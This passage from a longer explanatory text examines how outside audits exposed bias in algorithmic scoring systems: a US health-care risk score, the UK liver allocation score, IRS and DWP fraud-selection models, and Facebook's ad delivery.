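A score that tracked illness would have selected more Black patients, who had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, against 1.2 for other patients. A simple head count would have been misleading, because Black patients looked over-represented: they made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the people above the 97th percentile.

### How many patients lost out

To estimate how many more Black patients would qualify if the scores reflected illness equally for Black and white patients, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the Black patient the place if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients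 above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is best read as a measure of how unequally the existing score treated equally ill people near the cut-off. It does not forecast what a better score would achieve, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance. The swaps also gave healthy white patients' places only to sicker Black patients, never to sicker white ones.

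A separate set of experiments gives a better idea of what a replacement could do. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. For each model, the table gives the share of various outcomes that came from the 3% of patients it scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
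|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. (The starting point is 14.1% here and not 17.7% because the researchers trained this cost model on the hospital's own patients, while the commercial score came from national data.)

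The change would cost the hospital little. A model trained on illness is worse at finding expensive patients, but many of their expenses are unavoidable. The programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and the two models are almost level on avoidable costs, at 18.7% and 18.2%. A hospital interested only in savings would have done best with the avoidable-cost model, which would also have selected more Black patients. The operator gained little or nothing from the bad target, unlike the university that splits up a poor student's scholarship.

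In *Scientific American*'s article "Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm", Obermeyer explained that developers use cost because it is "a very efficient way to summarize" people's health needs, and the data is widely available and already clean. The industry also judged its products by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure of accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have ranked lower.

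These comparisons all assume, as health systems do, that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care. The audit did not test this assumption. Someone with five well-managed conditions might gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with two neglected ones. The study is strong evidence that the score misjudged who was ill, but weaker evidence of how much patients' health suffered as a result.

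### What the doctors and the manufacturer did

Doctors had a large say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the score, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from people with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the people with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

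The doctors also didn't find sicker patients in general. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for patients picked at random and 6.4% for patients picked by predicted illness. These figures don't prove poor judgement, because the doctors may have known things that the data didn't contain, and administrative rules kept some patients out. Still, the doctors' choices didn't make up for the biased target.

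The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and contacted it only after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This replication is the best reply to the objection that the audit covered a single hospital, but it extends the finding only to other users of the same product.

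The researchers and the company then jointly replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model alone. In this test, also run on stored data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 the two sides hoped to build the new label into a future version, but no hospital had yet used it to choose patients. Elsewhere in the industry, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

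Obermeyer and colleagues published a synthetic copy of these patients' records because the originals were confidential. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues and Mhasawade and colleagues both used that copy. The two later studies are useful tests of method, but they are not independent evidence that hospitals elsewhere have the same problem, or that it persists today.

### A liver for whoever gains the most

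The United Kingdom uses a score to allocate many of its donated livers, and the score's target has been public from the start. About 700 people are on the waiting list at any time, and BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that 69 had died the previous year before they could get a liver. The transplant authority, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced the current scheme in March 2018. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the authority expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

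When a suitable liver becomes available, software compares adults across the country, using 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor. It estimates how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if they decline, it goes to the patient with the next highest score.

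The estimates stop at five years, however. In symbols, the score is

E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)],

where T₁ is the number of years the patient would live with the liver, T₀ is the number without it, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Someone who would live for six years after the operation and someone who would live for forty both count as living for five.

In an invented example, a 65-year-old would survive one year without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would survive three years without and 40 with. The transplant would give the older patient 11 more years and the younger one 37. With survival capped at five years, the older patient's gain is 5 − 1 = 4 years and the younger one's is 5 − 3 = 2, so the older patient gets the liver. A ten-year cap would produce the same order, with gains of 9 and 7. The younger patient would come first only if the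 cap were longer than 14 years.

The developers set the cap at five years because they had no data for a longer period, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024). During an official consultation in 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for the young. The group could see the problem from a description of the target, without patient records.

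### How much age counts

To measure the effect, researchers in 2024 modelled the score using the ages and blood-test results of 1,808 patients assessed by the transplant unit in Edinburgh, and representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had the same median score, 56, on UKELD, the standard British measure of how ill patients are, which is based on blood tests. But the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

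| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. The cap is five years, or 1,826 days, and most patients of any age survive that long after a transplant, so everyone's prospects with a new liver look much the same. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. They find this ironic, because the main argument for the new score was that it would account for survival after the operation.

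A liver specialist in Birmingham told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. The modelling supports a weaker claim. Some older patients could score highly enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American score and the one used by Eurotransplant, which matches organs across several European countries, did not give priority by age.

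It is harder to establish whether the older patients were in more danger. If they would have died within nine months while the younger ones could wait for more than two years, then the benefit score reflects an important risk that UKELD leaves out. But, as with the people who got homes in Allegheny County, nobody finds out how patients who get a liver would have fared without one. The researchers who modelled the liver score warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make its predictions inaccurate.

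The youngest patients may not gain the most from a liver transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, and estimates a gain of 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These estimates also have a cut-off, though later than five years, so they probably still understate the gain for the young. They don't support a score that rates the benefit to older patients at nearly twice the benefit to younger ones, nor do they support the invented example, in which the younger patient gains more than three times as much.

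The score also predicted that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant. Nobody could have guessed this fault from the score's target. The developers had fitted one model to data from patients with cancer and another to data from patients without it, and perhaps the cancer patients in their data were healthier in other ways. Each model looked reasonable by itself, and according to Narayanan and colleagues the mistake could be found only by running simulated patients through both. Under the score, people with cancer rarely received livers during the scheme's first three years. A committee paper from NHS Blood and Transplant shows that by 2020 the scheme's monitors were worried about how many offers these patients received. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022.

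### The authority's defence

In 2023, before the modelling appeared, Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to BBC News. She said the authority must stop people dying on the waiting list and "transplant those who are most in need", but acknowledged that waiting was very stressful for young patients. Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than people over 60, and by 2023 the gap was 156 days.

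The scheme officially allocates livers by benefit, and the score was designed for that aim rather than for need. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, distinguishes three goals. Allocation by need puts the sickest patients first, allocation by utility favours those who would live longest after the operation, and allocation by benefit favours those who would gain the most life from it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation comparing all three with the previous system, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

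What counts as a fault depends on the goal. The five-year cap does little harm if the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future, and older patients should then come first if they really are closer to death. But if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, the cap leaves out most of what a young person stands to gain. The authority has claimed both aims, but in its defence it has answered only the critics who share the first.

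Some evidence on deaths supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that mortality on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not decline. Death rates on the list also evened out across age groups, according to the age modelling research.

The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). The pandemic disrupted part of that period. The authority also replaced regional lists with a national one on the day it introduced the score, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects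 of the two changes. Patients in regions with long lists might have done better under a national system with any sensible score.

The score also allocates only livers from brain-dead donors. Hospitals themselves choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile-duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, says these livers have been "a lifeline" for some younger patients. Doctors often diagnose the disease in people in their twenties or thirties.

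### The 2025 review

In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme. Seven patient organisations submitted a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked the authority to reconsider the weight given to age and to count more of the years beyond the cap, now that longer records exist. They also wanted the score, which counts a day of illness the same as a healthy one, to take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient had waited more than three years and spent much of that time too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

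Narayanan and colleagues point out that weighting years of life by their quality tends to push disabled people down the list. The charities' proposal differs in that it would give more priority to people who are suffering while they wait, but it would be difficult to put into practice because there are few validated ways to measure quality of life in this setting.

The committee's draft recommendations moved much closer to the critics' position, judging by *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's September 2025 reply. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need that would also include quality of life and more clinical factors. It also proposed a public calculator and an immediate appeals process, and said the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.

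Narayanan and colleagues considered removing age altogether, but preferred better data or a deliberate adjustment to the age balance of recipients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule about inputs gives more support for removal. Among equally ill patients, being older raises the predicted benefit over five years. If being older lowers the benefit over a lifetime, then by that rule the developers should leave age out. A longer cap would address the cause more directly. But a score based on need would not count years of life gained, so the case for removing age would then depend on whether older patients die sooner than equally ill younger patients.

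In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have (*Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). A month later, its medical director announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the benefit score as the method in use. Patients have some reason to be impatient. PSC Support complained that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

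## Audits of tax and benefit fraud selection

A high score can get a patient extra care or a new liver. A taxpayer or benefit claimant with a high score gets an investigation, so the harm falls on the people whom the software picks, especially those who have made no error. (A tax audit is an authority's check of someone's return, not a test of the software that picked the return.)

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits roughly one return in 200. It conducts about 70% of these audits by letter, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). In a letter audit, the IRS asks for proof of an item on the return and generally disallows the item if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. It often holds back the refund until the audit ends.

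### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns. The gap is 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large compared with the overall audit rate of 0.54%. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

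To fill in the missing data on race, the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents, to estimate the probability that the person is Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first counts someone with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

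Suppose the true audit rates are 2% for Black taxpayers and 0.5% for others, and there are two equally large neighbourhoods, one 20% Black and the other 80%. Their audit rates will be 0.8% and 1.7%. The first method gives rates of 1.52% for Black taxpayers and 0.98% for others, a gap of 0.54 points, because it assigns part of every audit to each group. The second divides the 0.9-point rise in the audit rate between neighbourhoods by the 60-point rise in the probability that a taxpayer is Black, which gives the correct gap of 1.5 points. But if the mostly Black neighbourhood also gets more audits because it is poorer, this estimate will be too high.

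If D is the true gap, the two methods give

first estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

second estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b),

where Y is 1 for an audited return, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and b is the estimated probability. When both covariances are positive, the truth lies between the two estimates. To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where voters report their own race, and found that both were positive. One state's voters may not represent the whole country, but other ways of estimating race gave similar results.

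### Which errors the IRS looks for

Much of the gap concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers and pays out even to people who owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it that year, but in recent years claimants have accounted for 40% or more of all individual audits. The focus on claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement.

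Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this does not fully explain the gap. Even among claimants, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

The main programme for selecting claimants for audit is automated, and the IRS has said publicly that its model is designed to find overclaimed refundable credits, money the government should not have paid out. It could instead target all under-reported tax. For example, a plumber might hide most of his income, evade $12,000 in tax and wrongly receive a $2,000 credit because his reported income is low. A woman might claim $3,000 for a nephew who lived with her for five months, when the rules require more than half the year. A model that predicts overclaimed credits would rank the woman first, but the plumber would rank first, by $14,000 to $3,000, if it predicted total under-reporting.

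Elzayn and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The claimants who under-reported the most tax tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children. In the researchers' simulations, Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants when selection targeted overclaimed credits, and fewer when it targeted total under-reported tax. The second target would also uncover more unpaid tax, but audits would cost more on average because more of them would examine business income and deductions.

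Whether the gap in audit rates reflects a real difference in errors depends on which errors are counted. Among claimants with similar amounts of under-reported tax, the IRS still audits Black claimants more. However, their overclaimed credits are larger on average, so some of the gap would remain even if the model predicted its chosen target perfectly. The actual gap is larger than the difference in overclaiming would explain. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as proxies for child custody, may predict errors better for some groups than for others. They call the evidence for this suggestive because the IRS keeps the details of its model confidential.

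The health-care score used cost as a proxy for illness, though nobody had chosen to ignore illness itself. The IRS's choice is harder to call a mistake, because a government may care more about money it wrongly pays out than about money it fails to collect. But by this estimate, that preference reduces the revenue it collects, and Black claimants bear much of the burden.

### How the cost of an audit shifts it towards the poor

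*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studied income instead of race. In about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, richer people were more likely to under-report their tax by at least $200, and the highest earners under-reported by the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the lowest earners faced a higher audit rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

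The researchers trained models on some of the random audits and tested them on the rest. They assumed that the IRS would audit the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores. The simple model resembles the IRS's traditional method, while the random forest, which combines many decision trees, is more flexible.

| What the model predicts | Tax recovered | Audits that find no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
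|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (simple model) | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Chance of an error (random forest) | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Amount of the error (random forest) | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The second model was wrong only 3.5% of the time because it left out the top fifth of earners, whose errors are larger but harder to predict. When the model predicted the amount of the error instead, audits shifted towards high earners and the IRS recovered more than three times as much money. But nearly a quarter of these audits found nothing significant, so more people were audited needlessly.

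Black and colleagues also tried to correct the second model with standard fairness constraints. One required people who had made an error to be equally likely to face an audit at every income level. Recovered tax fell to $0.7 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. Changing the model's target improved both fairness and revenue more than adding constraints to a model with the wrong target.

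That result changes once the calculation includes the cost of each audit. In this invented example, the IRS can check the poorer taxpayer by letter but has to send an examiner to the richer one.

| | Poorer taxpayer | Richer taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Unpaid tax if there is an error | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected amount | $1,800 | $20,000 |
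| Cost of the audit | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected return per dollar | $36 | $10 |

A system that ranks people by the chance of an error or by return per dollar picks the poorer taxpayer, while one that ranks them by the expected amount picks the richer taxpayer. Both audits are worth doing, since each brings in far more than it costs. But if the IRS has only $2,000, it can audit the richer taxpayer and expect $20,000, or audit 40 people like the poorer one and expect $72,000. On average, four of those 40 will have made no error.

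The same thing happened in Black and colleagues' simulations. By their estimate, auditing someone in the top tenth of earners can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the simulated IRS had a budget of $125 million and chose audits by return per dollar, almost all of them were of people on lower incomes, even when the model predicted dollar amounts. It recovered $21.1 billion, about twice as much as in the best result above, for a quarter of the cost.

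That figure is probably too high. The researchers based their costs on ordinary audits, many of them short exchanges of letters, but based the amounts of unpaid tax on research audits that examine returns almost line by line. A letter asking where a child lives won't uncover everything that a full examination would. Letters are also cheap partly because the IRS decides against people who don't reply. Black and colleagues cite an earlier study of letter audits of the credit, in which up to 75% of cases were decided against the taxpayer because the taxpayer didn't reply, the mail was undeliverable or the evidence was insufficient. Some of those people may have been entitled to the money.

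The return per dollar matters most when money is short. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail and 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. Black and colleagues conclude that a larger budget could bring in more revenue and spread audits more fairly. They didn't have the IRS's models, so they could show what these objectives would do but not exactly how the agency arrived at its pattern of audits.

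The IRS has since taken up some of this research. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included three IRS staff, reported that the agency was incorporating the paper's results and related studies into its selection methods. That doesn't establish whether the IRS has changed the priority it gives to refundable credits, or whether the racial gap is smaller than in the 2014 returns.

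### Errors that only an investigation reveals

The American studies depended on random audits. Without them, researchers know about errors only among the people someone chose to investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claims, of which 5% are fraudulent. Staff investigate 400 randomly chosen claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 20 and 5 frauds respectively. A developer who treats every other claim as honest will train a model to predict four times as much fraud in the first district. Counting only the investigated claims gives the correct 5% for both, but this works because staff chose at random. In practice, investigators follow up suspicions, and the people they suspect are likely to differ from other claimants.

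The IRS avoids this by auditing about 15,000 randomly chosen taxpayers a year. Henderson and colleagues developed a method for learning from audits that also bring in money. It gives every return a known chance of selection, then gives more weight to audited returns that were unlikely to be picked. For example, a population might contain 100 risky returns with $1,000 unreported on each and 900 ordinary returns with $100 unreported on each. If the IRS audits all the risky returns and a random tenth of the ordinary ones, the average across its 190 audits is $574. Counting each audited ordinary return ten times brings the average to $190, the true figure for all 1,000 returns.

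In tests on past IRS data, selecting only the returns with the highest predicted revenue led to badly biased estimates of under-reporting. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. But random audits burden honest people, and the IRS is under pressure to do fewer of them. They also miss some errors. Black and colleagues cite research suggesting that random audits understate evasion by high earners, so the case for auditing the rich may be stronger than the paper's figures imply.

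Many investigations of benefit systems lack a random sample. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that Sweden's system disproportionately selected marginalised groups for fraud investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A disproportion alone can't establish that the software is wrong about those groups. That requires knowing how often members of each group commit fraud, including those the software did not select.

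### The UK's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. A machine-learning model scores requests, and a member of staff decides whether to pay the ones it flags.

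DWP introduced the model in 2021 after a wave of fraud. The National Audit Office had reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the first year and a half of online applications (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Before the model, applicants had to attend an interview, so the new system was quicker for most honest people.

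What the model predicts is less clear. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), citing press reports, states that DWP used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud. An honest mistake would then count as fraud, and people who find forms difficult would look like fraudsters. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds many other details on the grounds that they could help fraudsters. In its own evaluation, DWP counts a flag as correct if staff then refuse the advance. A refusal isn't proof of fraud either, so the model could be learning partly from staff members' mistakes.

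Coston proposes a test for such cases. A model passes only if it predicts the intended outcome clearly better than it predicts something it shouldn't be predicting. DWP could use honest mistakes as the outcome the model shouldn't predict, provided staff recorded which refusals involved suspected deceit. A pass would be evidence that the model isn't simply detecting mistakes, but a failure would be inconclusive.

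DWP's first known analysis of bias, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities in both flags and outcomes for every characteristic it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, with the details of the affected groups blacked out. DWP's fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, followed in July 2025. Its figures are ratios, so a ratio of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

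| Group | Compared with | Rate of flags | Rate of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

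(People aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but they make up only 0.1% of the data.)

DWP considers a result good if the ratios for how often a group is flagged and how often those flags are correct point in the same direction. By that standard, the model works for young people, who are flagged more often and whose flags are more often correct, but fails for people over 45, who are also flagged more often but whose flags are less often correct. DWP concedes that for these older groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

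The standard is too lenient, as the figures for couples show. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from single people, and staff refuse 50 of them. Among 10,000 requests from couples, it would flag 83, and staff would refuse about 10. So 73 couples would be checked and then paid, compared with 50 single people. DWP counts this as a good result because both ratios are below 1. Couples face more unnecessary checks than single people if staff refuse more than about a fifth of flagged single claimants.

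The refusal rate after a flag is about the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which could mean that the model is responding to a real difference in fraud. But even with similar accuracy among the people flagged, non-UK nationals in this example would face about 117 unnecessary checks for every 50 faced by the same number of UK nationals.

A lower refusal rate also does not prove that the model treats a group more strictly, because the rate depends on the average risk of the people flagged, not on the risk at which the model starts flagging them. Suppose it flags everyone whose risk of fraud is above 30%. If the flagged older people mostly have a risk of 35%, while the younger ones include organised fraudsters with a risk of 90%, staff will refuse a much smaller share of the older people, even though the threshold was the same.

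DWP sends staff a random sample of requests, including some that the model rates as low-risk, and doesn't tell them which requests the model has flagged. Flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely as those in the random sample to be fraudulent, by staff's judgement. This is good evidence that the model picks out requests that staff are more likely to refuse. If the random sample is large enough, DWP could also break it down by age and nationality to estimate how often the model misses fraud or wrongly flags people in each group. The published comparisons by age and nationality include refusals only among flagged requests.

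DWP published no comparison for race, sex or most other legally protected characteristics, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The American research suggests that this is overstated, because Elzayn and colleagues could estimate a range for the racial gap even though their tax data had no records of race.

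### DWP's answer

In the 2025 assessment, DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Its main defence is that a person makes every decision, a check that Australia's Robodebt scheme largely lacked. It also points out that people whom the model flags and staff then approve wait a median of only one day longer for their money, a much smaller burden than a frozen tax refund. But up to half of these people could have waited longer than that, and the figure leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

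Critics often include disabled people among those harmed by the model. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* states that the model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The 2025 figures support the claim about older people and arguably the one about nationality. They give less support to the claim about disabled people, since people who reported an illness were flagged about a third as often as others. However, reported illness isn't the same as disability, and the earlier, redacted analysis may have shown something different.

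In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without taking action. DWP had shown it confidential evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). This is weak reassurance, because the IRS doesn't use race either and its system still selects Black taxpayers far more often. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with foreigners being flagged at 2.27 times the British rate, unless people from outside the EU account for the difference.

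The model's benefits are smaller than DWP's defence might suggest. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Trendall calculates that this is fewer than 0.2% of applications a year. DWP wouldn't say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. It credits its wider controls with a much larger fall in fraud, but its estimate of the remaining loss runs from zero to £60 million, a range repeated in Schofield's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). That range is too wide to work out what share of the fraud the model catches.

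### From advances to existing claims

DWP is now testing a model on people who already receive Universal Credit. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reported that the model helps choose which claims staff should review, and that staff will make all the decisions. The reviews are not new. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check an award for "incorrectness", which may or may not result from fraud (CPAG, *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*). This broad target is explicit, and it makes more sense here than for advances because a review can correct honest mistakes as well as catch fraud.

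The burden could also fall on many more people. DWP expects to review more than two million by the end of the decade, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's summary of its own investigation. One man told the group that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". The group also reports that DWP's internal analyses showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in several pilot models.

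Four weeks before the news of the test, DWP had answered a parliamentary question from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, who asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). The word "directly" leaves open whether DWP uses models to select people for review by staff, since such models don't themselves refer anyone for a fraud investigation. In the same answer, DWP lists Targeted Case Reviews among its measures against fraud and commits to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt by 2031. Gross savings don't subtract the cost of the checks, or account for the time and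 worry of people who turn out to have claimed correctly.

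## Outside tests of adverts, hiring, pay and rents

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare a health-care score with blood tests because they had the hospital's records. Researchers without such access can test a system in four main ways. They can send it paired inputs, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They can become customers, for instance by buying adverts and checking who sees them. They can pool data that workers or users donate. Or they can compare prices between places where companies use a system and places where they don't.

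### How an advert auction skews delivery

Whenever a Facebook user's screen has room for an advert, the site's owner, Meta, holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

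where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave Meta's software to choose the bid for each user.

Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job to every adult in a city. The software bids $2 a click and predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 5 cents, the job advert wins every auction for men and none for women.

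The same thing can happen when the software predicts equal click rates for both sexes. If it expects 3% of each to click, the job advert is worth 6 cents for everyone. But if shops compete harder for women, so that the best rival advert is worth 7 cents for women and 5 for men, women still never see the job advert. Real auctions vary from moment to moment, so the skew is usually partial.

In 2019, the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported that their adverts for careers in science and technology had reached more men than women, although they had not targeted either sex. Women who saw the adverts were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest was an unlikely explanation. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that the adverts reached fewer women because women were more expensive to reach.

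Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same advert for the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. Budget alone can therefore skew who sees an advert, and an employer with little to spend may reach fewer women without knowing it.

The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. An advert for bodybuilding went mostly to men and one for cosmetics mostly to women, and the picture mattered far more than the words. To find out whether this depended on users' reactions, they made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the adverts targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% male for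 the invisible "female" ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and predicted who would like them.

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job with the same budget, target audience and timing. All the adverts faced the same competition, so the price of reaching women could not explain why some reached mostly men and others mostly women. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Among the housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%.

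Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to target white voters in some parts of the state and Black voters in others. They then inferred race from the locations that Facebook reported. For the housing adverts, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case people in different places wanted different homes. The results cover only a small set of adverts, so they can't establish how skewed job and housing adverts are in general.

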